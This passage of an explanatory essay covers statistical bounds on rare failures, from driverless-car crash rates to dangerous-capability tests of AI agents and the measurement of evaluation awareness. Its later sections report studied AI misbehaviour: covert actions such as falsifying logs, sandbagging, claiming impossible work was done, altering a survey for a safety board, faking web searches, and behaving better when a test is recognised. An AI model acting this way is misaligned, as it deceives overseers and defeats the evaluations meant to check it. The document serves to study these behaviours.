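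Real miles differ in difficulty, but the bound on the failure rate still holds for the average mile as long as the mix stays the same. If only a tenth of the miles were in rain, the bound for rainy miles alone is ten times higher. The trial gives no bound for conditions the cars have never driven in. Waymo's five areas have no appreciable snowfall, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

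The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful, because every car in a fleet may run the same software. One faulty map could cause several crashes in a single day, while human drivers' mistakes are mostly unrelated. As with repeated runs of one task, this correlation makes miles without a failure weaker evidence of safety than they would be if failures were independent.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a few failures can allow confidence in a car to grow towards certainty. An isolated failure among millions of successful miles shows that the miles don't all succeed or fail together, so the successes on either side of it are stronger evidence that the car is reliable. Several failures in a row require more testing than the same number spread out.

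### What a software update does to the evidence

An update can change the failure rate, so miles driven with the old software can't simply be counted as trials of the new software. The strictest response is to restart the count after each update. Suppose Waymo had installed a new version in every car at the beginning of April 2026. That version would have driven 50.7 million miles by the end of June. Even with no fatal crashes, the upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 5.9 per 100 million miles, about five times the national death rate.

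If Waymo didn't revise its earlier counts, it had about 27 injury crashes in those three months, or 0.53 per million miles. This is 86% below the benchmark of 3.77, with a 95% interval of 79% to 91%. A version that drove for only one quarter could therefore show a large reduction in injury crashes without data from earlier versions.

Waymo instead pools all its versions. It argues that dividing the miles would reduce statistical power, and that recent versions account for most of the driving anyway. Pooling is a sound way to measure the effect of the whole fleet so far. If versions with failure rates p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on drove n<sub>1</sub>, n<sub>2</sub> and so on miles, the probability of no failures is approximately

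$$e^{-(n_1p_1+n_2p_2+\dots)}$$

A record with no failures puts an upper bound on the average failure rate across versions, weighted by the miles each one drove. If the newest version drove a tenth of the miles and the others had a failure rate of zero, the newest version's rate could be ten times that bound.

An evaluator can still use some of the evidence from the old version if she has reason to think that an update didn't make the car less safe. Suppose that, after seeing the old version's record, she is 95% sure that it meets the safety limit and 90% sure that the new version is at least as safe. The chance that she is wrong about either is at most 15%, so she can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the limit. More miles with the old version could raise this minimum to 90% at most. If the car instead went through ten updates, each with a 1% chance of making it less safe, the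 minimum would fall from 95% to 85%.

Zhao and colleagues generalize this idea by using a joint prior for the failure rates before and after a change. They also consider an argument for treating the rate as constant despite updates. A simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, might stay the same while the main driving software changes, and might determine how often the car has a serious accident. However, new driving software makes new kinds of mistake, which the safety system may be worse at catching.

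They advise against extrapolating from disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over. A falling rate of disengagements helps developers plan, but it can't show that the remaining failures are harmless.

### Adding what the evaluator already believes

The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the RAND result as correct if distance without an accident is the *only* evidence of safety. Developers usually have other evidence too, because they run simulations, verify parts of the design and test safety systems separately. Strigini, Bev Littlewood and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to combine such evidence with a record of failure-free operation, originally for systems such as those that protect nuclear reactors. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to cars, which sometimes fail.

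Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. An evaluator rarely has such detailed beliefs, and if she picks a prior for convenience, it may contain assumptions she can't defend. In conservative Bayesian inference, she makes only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its engineering goal". Of the many priors that fit this statement, the method finds the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the car, so any of the others would give at least as much.

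Let ε be the goal, θ her prior confidence that the car meets it, and b the higher failure rate that she wants to rule out. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its probability on just two rates. With no failures, one of them is exactly ε, because that is the rate among good cars that makes a clean record least likely. The other is just above b, because the cars that are only slightly too dangerous are the hardest to expose. After n miles without a failure, her confidence c that the rate is at most b is therefore given by

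$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-b}\right)^n \approx \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\,e^{(b-\varepsilon)n}$$

The first factor is her prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio between the two rates. The table shows how many miles without a death she would need for 95% confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

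| Prior confidence in the goal | Goal: 1% of the human rate | Goal: half the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 943 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 540 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 137 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point, that high prior confidence could bring the required testing down to a feasible level. But a sceptical evaluator needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. (A death would also be costly. If the lowest failure rate she considers possible is 10<sup>−15</sup> per mile, a single one raises the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.)

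### Is the prior doing all the work?

For short test distances, critics can rightly object that the conclusion comes mostly from the prior. In the last row of the table, it comes entirely from the prior, because there is no driving. In the case that needs 69 million miles, the evaluator's prior odds are 9 to 1 and her final odds are 19 to 1, so the driving only about doubles the odds. A car as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 47% chance of covering that distance without a death.

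The prior therefore needs supporting evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at past systems that passed similar checks and finding what fraction proved free of safety faults after long use. This is a sensible approach for a simple emergency-stop system but much less convincing for a whole driverless car, because few such cars have been in use for long and nobody can verify the learned parts of their software in the same way. Simulations help only to the extent that they resemble real roads.

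The method does prevent the mistake of choosing a prior that looks cautious but isn't. Suppose the evaluator is 90% confident that the car meets the stricter goal and, to be on the safe side, assigns the remaining 10% to a rate ten times the human one. After 69 million miles without a death, her confidence would be over 99.99%, because such a dangerous car would almost certainly have killed someone by then. If she instead assigns the 10% to a rate just above the human one, her confidence would be 95%. Zhao and colleagues warn that naive attempts at caution can produce such overconfidence. Their method takes the lower figure, but it can't establish whether her original 90% was justified.

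## Tasks an agent has never completed: estimates from milestones

An AI agent that has failed every test of a dangerous skill might still succeed in future, just as a driverless car that has never killed anyone might still kill someone. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested agents on self-proliferation, which includes tasks such as setting up their own infrastructure and acquiring resources. The agents completed none of the tasks, so the researchers had to estimate how high their success rate could still be.

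Ten failures leave a lot of room. Suppose the evaluator begins with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n failures, the probability that the rate is above x is (1 − x)<sup>n+1</sup>. With ten failures, this probability falls to 2.5% at

$$x = 1-0.025^{1/11} \approx 0.28$$

She can therefore be 97.5% sure that the success rate is below about 28%. To bring this limit down to 1%, she would need 367 failures in a row.

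An evaluator should also check that the agent had a chance to succeed. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 tasks that no agent had ever passed honestly, from a benchmark of work in a computer terminal. Only 78 of them qualified as candidates for genuinely unsolved tasks. On one of the others, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in infrastructure failures before the agent did any substantive work. Eighteen failures would normally put a 95% upper bound of 15% on the success rate, but these contain no information about the agent.

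### Multiplying the stages

Phuong and colleagues divided each task into milestones that the agent has to pass in order. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, it has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. The evaluator runs the agent several times at each stage. For every stage after the first, she prepares the environment as if the agent had already passed the earlier milestones, for example by putting a human's solution in place. If M<sub>i</sub> means that the agent passes milestone i, and there are k milestones, the success rate for the whole task is

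$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\cdots P(M_k \mid M_{k-1})$$

Splitting a task into stages makes a low success rate much easier to estimate. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 20% of the time, so that it completes the whole task in 0.16% of runs. An evaluator who runs the whole task 100 times has an 85% chance of seeing no successes. If she instead runs each stage 100 times, she can expect about 20 successes at each, and the standard error of the product of the four pass rates will be about 41% of the true rate. She would need about 3,700 complete runs to estimate the rate as precisely.

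Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that splitting a task never increases the variance of the estimate, for a given number of runs per stage. Their proof omits some small terms in the variance of a product, but the result also holds with the exact formula. They point out that reliability engineers use a similar technique, subset simulation, to estimate the probability that a structure or machine will fail.

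### From 28% to 1 in 2,700

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a DeepMind task called "Implement paper", which had four milestones. Two AI models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Using an independent uniform prior for each milestone, the researchers calculated an upper bound below 1 in 2,700 for the success rate on the whole task. This bound is over 700 times lower than the 28% bound from ten failures at the whole task, but it required only four times as many runs, each covering just one stage.

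The table shows how the bound depends on the data and the assumptions. All the bounds are at the 97.5% level. Those without a prior are confidence bounds, calculated like the bound for miles without a crash.

| Failures | Assumptions | Upper bound on whole-task success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 at the whole task | Uniform prior for the whole task | 28% |
| 10 at the whole task | Uniform prior for each of four stages | 13% |
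| 10 at each of four stages | Uniform prior for each stage, stages independent | 1 in 2,700 |
| 10 at each of four stages | No prior, stages independent | 1 in 16,600 |
| 10 at each of four stages | No prior, stages succeed or fail together | 8.8% |

The prior accounts for part of the difference. A uniform prior for each of four stages implies an average success rate of ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 6.25%, before anyone has run the agent. For a task with 20 stages, the average would be about one in a million. An evaluator could therefore make an agent look less dangerous just by dividing the task into more stages. But the prior can't be the main reason for the low bound, because the confidence bound uses no prior and is even lower.

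The assumption that the stages are independent matters far more. Suppose an agent starts 8.8% of its runs with a good plan, passes every stage in those runs, and fails every stage in the rest. Forty stage runs would all fail with probability 2.5%, so the DeepMind record can't rule this agent out. Yet it would complete the whole task in 8.8% of its runs. Multiplying the stage pass rates gives too low a figure because an agent that has passed the first stage must have made a good plan, while an agent that starts the second stage from a prepared state may not have. If the stages could depend on each other in this way, 40 failed stage runs would be no better evidence than 40 failures at the whole task.

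Prepared states can mislead even without a hidden cause of this kind. An agent that takes over a human's tidy files may do better than it would with its own, which would make the estimate too high. It may also do worse because it doesn't know how the files were made. The evaluator can avoid the first problem by starting each stage from the agent's own successful runs of the previous stage, if there are any.

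### Milestone estimates against observed success

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo could already complete some of the time. The tasks involved puzzles, calculations and short programs. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish, and each stage 100 times from states that the agent had reached by itself. Strict grading of the complete runs required the right answer at every milestone, in order. The researchers also graded the same runs on the final answer alone. The table shows five of the tasks, with the upper end of the 97.5% interval in brackets.

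| Task | Milestone estimate | Success, every milestone in order | Success, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following clues through text files | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% |
| Analysing a table of food sales | 77% (84%) | 73% | 95% |
| Debugging a program and using its output | 36% (45%) | 30% | 40% |
| Doubling a number again and again | 95% (97%) | 96% | 96% |

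Under strict grading, the estimates were good. The observed rate fell outside the interval for only one of the ten tasks. On that task the agent succeeded once in 100 runs, and the interval's upper limit was 0.3%. An agent with a true rate of 0.3% would succeed at least once in 100 runs about a quarter of the time.

When only the final answer counted, the observed rate was above the upper limit for seven of the ten tasks. Chance could easily explain two of these gaps, 25% against a limit of 23% and 76% against 75%, but not the larger ones, such as 79% against 48%.

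The estimates were too low because the agents found other ways to reach the answer. In the freon task, they passed the milestones in order in 58% of runs but got the final answer right in 91%, so about a third of runs succeeded by a route that the milestone method doesn't count. An agent might do the steps in a different order, skip one or find an approach that nobody anticipated. The estimate was accurate for the doubling task, where each answer depends on the previous one and there are few other routes.

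Højmark and colleagues chose tasks that suited the method, with each stage depending on the one before. They expect the bias to be worse on complex work, such as debugging a large program, where an agent could sensibly start with any of several bugs. Their results can't show how large the error is for very rare successes, because the agents completed all but one of the tasks at least a quarter of the time. But the error is an underestimate, which is a serious problem for a safety test. A bound of 1 in 2,700 on one route to a dangerous goal doesn't limit the chance of success by other routes, and a developer who relies on it may release an agent that is more capable than the bound suggests.

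### Counting an expert's help

If an agent can't get past a milestone, the milestone method has no successful run to build on. Phuong and colleagues had a fallback for this, called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, it proposes N possible continuations, and a program sorts them from most to least probable according to the AI model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that she thinks will make progress. If she picks number i, the method charges the agent log<sub>2</sub>(i(i + 1)) bits of help. Converting the bits back into a probability gives

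$$P(\text{success}) \approx \prod_{j} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

where i<sub>j</sub> is the position of the expert's choice at step j. The factor is 1/2 for the first continuation on the list, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. If she picks the first, the first again and then the third, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 2%. These factors add up to 1 over all possible positions, so they form a probability distribution, but nothing ties them to the agent's actual chance of making progress.

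Højmark and colleagues explain the flaw by comparing the method to importance sampling, in which a researcher makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. The correct factor for each step is the probability of the chosen continuation when the agent acts alone, divided by its probability when the expert chooses. If almost any continuation would make progress, this factor should be close to 1, but the factor in expert best-of-N is never more than 1/2.

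The agent completed the doubling task without help in 96% of runs, yet expert best-of-N estimated its success rate at 0.4%. An expert who picked the first continuation at each of eight steps would get almost exactly this estimate, since (1/2)<sup>8</sup> is 0.39%. Over all ten tasks, the highest estimate was 14%, although the agents completed seven of the tasks at least 40% of the time. The estimates came from only three assisted runs per task, and the researchers left failed runs out of the average. Counting those runs as zeros would have lowered the estimates further.

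A better formula for converting bits into probabilities wouldn't solve the problem, because tasks that need the same number of bits can have very different success rates. Suppose someone adds trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task. Each step adds at least one bit of help but hardly changes the agent's chance of success. With enough of these steps, the easy task needs as many bits as a hard one.

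Expert best-of-N can still help find out whether an agent has the beginnings of a skill. It works on tasks with no natural milestones, and the expert can steer the agent into situations it would rarely reach alone. However, it takes a lot of work, because the expert has to read several continuations at every step.

### When the agent can try again

The DeepMind bound applies to one complete trial, but a deployed agent may try many times. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many failures an evaluator must see to bound the risk over a series of attempts, each at a single milestone. They call a record with no successes a clean sheet, and show that its value depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

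If an agent has a 1% chance of passing a milestone on each attempt, its chance of passing four milestones within 100 attempts depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs only four successes among the 100 attempts, and its chance is 1.8%.

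The researchers bound the risk by counting the points at which the necessary successes could occur. With k milestones and B attempts, an uninterrupted run of k successes can start at B − k + 1 points. If failures erase everything, the probability of finishing is therefore at most

$$(B-k+1)\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k$$

where p<sub>i</sub> is the success probability at milestone i. If the agent keeps its progress, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, and the first factor becomes the number of ways to choose k attempts out of B. For four milestones and 100 attempts, that raises the factor from 97 to about 3.9 million.

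Suppose the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent in the example has at most a 1% chance of finishing. Under the paper's rule, she needs 9 failures at each milestone, or 36 in all, if the agent loses its progress when it fails. If it keeps its progress, she needs 130 at each milestone, or 520 in all. She couldn't use the rule if the agent succeeded even once.

Many real tasks have checkpoints that save progress at some milestones but not at others. As the tolerated risk ε gets very small, the number of failures required approaches

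$$\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{B^a}{a!\,\varepsilon}\right)^{1/K}$$

Here 1 − α is the confidence level, a is the number of segments between checkpoints that the agent is still unlikely to complete in B attempts, and K is the number of milestones in those segments. For four milestones, giving the agent ten times as many attempts multiplies the required number of failures by 1.8 if the agent loses all its progress, by 3.2 if there is one checkpoint halfway, and by 10 if it keeps all of it.

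Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that no evaluator can manage with substantially fewer runs on average in this limit, even if she chooses each run based on earlier results. They also prove that she has to divide her runs about equally among the milestones in the difficult segments and use almost none elsewhere. A segment that the agent would almost certainly complete within its budget is no obstacle, so failures there add little evidence. These efficiency results assume an agent with no chance of passing any milestone, because they concern the number of runs needed when every run fails.

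The researchers then applied their method to the DeepMind record of ten failures at each of four milestones. They calculated, again with 97.5% confidence, how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. If the agent loses all its progress after each failure, the limit is 169 attempts, or 185 according to a computer-assisted proof. If it keeps its progress, the limit is only 10. A software agent usually keeps the programs it has installed and the files it has written, so the lower figure is probably more realistic for many tasks.

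Even that figure depends on assumptions that the 40 failures don't test. The agent must have no other route to the goal, and its chance of passing each milestone must stay at or below the rate measured from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The second assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if it passes every stage when it has made a good plan. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their result as a conditional calculation, not as a correction of DeepMind's bound, which concerned a single trial.

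### Running a 32-step task from start to finish

Once an agent can sometimes complete a whole task, the evaluator can count successes and needs none of these assumptions about stages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network on which an agent has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. An exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 7% to 65%. This interval is wide, but it covers success by any route the agent might take.

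Testing the steps separately could have produced a badly wrong estimate. Suppose AISI had run the agent ten times at each of the 32 steps, starting from a prepared state, and it had passed all 320 times. With a uniform prior for each step, its estimated success rate for the whole task would be (11/12)<sup>32</sup>, or 6%, and the 97.5% upper bound would be 14%. The priors assume that each step is as likely to be hard as easy, and over 32 steps this assumption affects the estimate more than the 320 passes do.

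The average number of steps completed can't replace a count of completed tasks either. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. It finished all 32 in three of its ten attempts and averaged about 18 in the other seven. The average would have been the same if every attempt had stopped at step 22 and none had succeeded. On E2E-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of complete research projects, agents also completed up to about 70% of the steps on average, but *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) reports that they finished at most 3% of the projects.

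The result of 3 in 10 is specific to AISI's conditions. The agent could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expects it would do better with more. The network also had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty, so the agent's success rate on a well-defended network could be much lower.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Doubling the number of successes looks like a large improvement, but both samples are small. Fisher's exact test calculates how surprising the difference would be if the two versions were equally good. It takes the total of 9 successes in 20 attempts as given and treats every way of distributing them among the attempts as equally likely. The probability that exactly 3 fall to the earlier version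 is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{3}\binom{10}{6}}{\binom{20}{9}} = \frac{120 \times 210}{167{,}960} = 0.150$$

Adding the probabilities of 2, 1 and 0 gives 0.185. Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles this to a two-sided p-value of 0.37. The later version would have needed to finish at least 9 of its 10 attempts for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

Ten attempts with each version are too few to show whether the newer checkpoint is better. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each version to have 80% power to detect the difference. Other results suggest that the newer checkpoint is better. It finished AISI's second simulated network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also describes the April version of Mythos Preview as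 much stronger than an early internal one, whose cyber abilities were close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version that AISI tested.

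## Fewer covert actions in tests: a changed model or a recognised test?

The estimates so far depend on the assumption that an agent behaves in a trial as it would in ordinary use. This is safe to assume for a towel-folding robot, but an AI model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better. This matters most when the trials measure how often the model does something its developer forbids.

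In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, AI models at the time weren't capable of full-blown schemes, so the researchers counted covert actions such as lying, withholding information, breaking rules on purpose and deliberately underperforming. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written rules against covert action and to follow them.

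They then ran 26 kinds of test in more than 180 environments, most of them very different from the training. OpenAI describes several in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026):

- In Log Falsification, the agent has to record values that exceed a limit, and can falsify them to avoid a penalty.
- In Impossible Coding Task, the agent can't complete its assignment but can claim that it did.
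- In Sandbagging QA, the agent learns that a high score on a set of questions will stop its developer from deploying it.
- In Powerseeking Survey Falsification, the agent fills in a private survey and then has to give a safety board a copy, which it can alter.

After the training, covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% of trials for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The researchers measured evaluation awareness by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that an AI model writes before it acts. This reasoning often included guesses that the model was being tested, and the training made such remarks more explicit. To find out whether the guesses affected covert actions, the researchers edited the reasoning. Removing the remarks made covert actions more common, and adding some made them less common.

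### Three ways to reach 0.4%

Suppose o3 recognises a share a of the tests. Let r<sub>1</sub> be its rate of covert action in the tests it recognises and r<sub>0</sub> its rate in the others. The evaluator observes the mixture

$$r = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

Very different values on the right can give the same observed rate:

| Explanation | Tests recognised | Rate when recognised | Rate when not recognised | Observed rate |
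|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action became rare everywhere | any share | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Some of both | 90% | 0% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Only recognition improved | 97% | 0% | 13% | 0.4% |

In the second row, when o3 did not suspect a test, it would act covertly ten times as often as the tests indicate. In the third, the training's only effect was to make o3 better at recognising tests.

The third explanation requires o3 to recognise 97% of the tests after training if it recognised none before. If it already recognised a fifth of them and behaved well in those, it would now have to recognise 97.5%. If only some tests tempt it to act covertly, these percentages apply to those tests. The second explanation requires less recognition, but it also implies a real improvement. The rate of covert action in unrecognised tests would have fallen from at least 13% to 4%, provided that recognising a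 test never makes covert action more likely.

As with the pill-follower and the floor-follower in ordinary mazes, more trials of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations, because any given count is equally likely under all three. Finding that the covert actions cluster in a few environments wouldn't help either, because those could be the environments that o3 fails to recognise or just the most tempting ones.

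Two hundred trials in which o3 did not suspect a test would distinguish between the first two rows, but it is hard to know whether o3 suspected one. If its rate of covert actions in such trials is 4%, there is a 99% chance of seeing three or more, compared with 5% if the rate is 0.4%.

The model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether it changed or recognised the test. OpenAI's post tracks a broader category called metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond the task's scenario. The table compares o3 late in its training for general capabilities with the version OpenAI released, so the changes come from OpenAI's ordinary training, not from the anti-scheming experiment.

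| Environment | Trials with metagaming | Trials with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In Log Falsification, o3 may have learned to act honestly for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. OpenAI says that it can't yet tell which. In Sandbagging QA, metagaming and misbehaviour rose together, so awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. (The agent is told there that it is in an evaluation, and it has a reason to do badly.)

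A model's frequent remarks about being tested can also prevent an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier AI model's alignment because such remarks made the results unreliable.

### Changing what the AI model believes

An evaluator who could control whether the AI model thinks it is in a test could measure r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>0</sub> separately. The edits to o3's reasoning were an attempt at this, and they are good evidence that recognition accounts for some of the low rate. They can't show how much, because the model may still suspect a test after a remark is deleted, which could keep the rate below r<sub>0</sub>.

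A simpler intervention is to announce the test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), one sentence announcing an alignment test made all 20 AI models less willing to start a war. If the sentence had no effect and each model were equally likely to move either way, all 20 would move in this direction in about one in a million experiments. The models come from only 13 families, whose members may react alike, but even if each family is counted once, all 13 would move in this direction in only about one in 8,000 experiments.

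However, announcing a test doesn't measure how often an AI model recognises one that nobody announces. The announcement also reveals what the evaluator is looking for, and an AI model that only suspects a test might guess that wrong. The AI models were also judging whether to start a war, which isn't the same as acting covertly to finish a task.

However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. This could fit with the earlier evidence if AI models often recognise a test without mentioning it. Trials with and without such a statement would then differ little in awareness, and so in behaviour. But the finding could also mean that most AI models don't act on what they notice. The same paper cites evidence that recognising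 a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently.

### Replaying real conversations

An evaluator can make the trial look like ordinary use instead of manipulating the model's awareness of being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The model being tested then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for misbehaviour.

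To find out whether these replays look like tests, the researchers had GPT-5.2 produce the replies and, in separate runs, judge whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched its reasoning for signs of test awareness.

| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
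| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

For the replays, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

These figures barely constrain the value of *a*. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every traditional test when asked, but mentioned an alignment test in at most about a quarter of the runs. The share it recognised without being asked could be anywhere in between. If o3 is similar, even the 97% required for the third explanation is possible, although nothing in its written reasoning suggests such a high figure.

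The evaluator also needs to know how often the AI model mistakes real use for a test. If b is that share, and the situations are otherwise alike, the rate of covert action in real use exceeds the rate in tests by

$$(a-b)(r_0-r_1)$$

If a model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real use for a test, the rates of 0% and 4% from the earlier example would give covert action rates of 0.4% in tests and 3.8% in real use, a gap of 3.4 percentage points. There is no gap if the model is equally likely to take a test or real use for a test (a = b).

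*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares test scenarios with records of AISI's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It distinguishes between tasks and environments that make a model suspect it is being tested. A strange task doesn't make the test less representative, because it would arouse the same suspicion in real use, but an unrealistic file system does.

Another advantage of replays is that the developer can check the forecasts after release. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Across several releases, when the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous AI model's rates. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the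 AI model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Test recognition probably didn't cause that error. Most of the largest errors remained when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so they attribute them to differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Differences in the environment can therefore cause a gap between tests and deployment even when the agent doesn't recognise the test.

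Agents that use tools are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. For coding agents, the researchers had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original code and past responses. When a third AI model was shown one real and one simulated continuation, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

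### Records from deployment

After release, the developer can look for covert actions directly, but ordinary conversations rarely contain the temptations that researchers build into tests. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 gives the AI model a reason to act covertly. A million conversations would then include about 100 of these. The model would act covertly in about four of them if its rate in such conversations is 4%, and most likely in none if its rate is 0.4%. A grader that wrongly flagged one conversation in 100,000 would add about ten false alarms, which would hide the difference unless someone checked every flagged conversation.

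Williams and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Their graders also rely on the AI model's reasoning to detect deception, so they would miss a deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

Records can at least show how often deployed AI models think about oversight. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and about 0.03% of replies in a sample from ChatGPT. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the real deployment environment. However, an AI model may believe someone is monitoring it without believing it is in a test. OpenAI points out that if good behaviour depends on this belief, the model will behave well in deployment only when it expects monitoring.

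### Signals inside the network

An AI model that never mentions a test may still represent it internally. Heidari and colleagues looked for such representations in six open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluator, and recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing its output. The average difference in activations within the pairs gives a direction, and a new prompt's score is the position of its activations along that direction.

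The score was tested on real conversations and on questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer of each of the six networks, the AUROC was above 0.7. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test question gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real conversation, and 0.5 is chance. All six networks therefore contain some information about whether a prompt is a test. But if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.7 lets an evaluator classify only about 64% of prompts correctly, which is far too imprecise to pick out the few tests that an AI model failed to recognise.

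The benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in topic, style and length, so the score may partly reflect those differences. Heidari and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the 16 pairs were matched for such features.

The score hardly predicted whether the AI models voiced awareness of being tested. At least 93.9% of each AI model's answers showed no sign of this awareness, and the correlation between the score and voiced awareness was below 0.19 in every layer. For four of the six AI models, a random direction predicted voiced awareness at least as well as the score did.

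The researchers then used a technique called steering to push four of the AI models along the direction while the models were writing. Pushing towards "test" raised spoken awareness by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in one small model, but by only about 0.2 in a larger one. The researchers didn't measure misbehaviour, so the experiment can't show whether the direction affects what the models do.

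Anthropic measured how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved when steered against spoken awareness of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this steering made the model more likely, in some cases, to take misaligned actions in tests designed to tempt it. This is the kind of evidence needed for the mixture model, because it comes closer to measuring r<sub>0</sub>. But steering may leave part of the recognition in place, and it may also change behaviour in unrelated ways. For example, strong steering made one of Heidari's AI models return empty answers.

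### A theory of what tests can certify

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, asks what an evaluator could learn from behaviour even with unlimited trials. He describes an agent in two steps. A perception map P turns each input s into a percept, and an emission map E turns the percept into a reply:

$$\text{reply} = E(P(s))$$

The agent can't tell apart inputs that give it the same percept. Each set of such inputs is a class, and the classes together form the agent's partition of the inputs. The central assumption is that the agent's reply depends only on the input's class. The agent carries no memory from one trial to the next, and any random numbers it uses count as part of the input. The evaluator also has a partition, and she can't grade two cases differently if they look the same to her.

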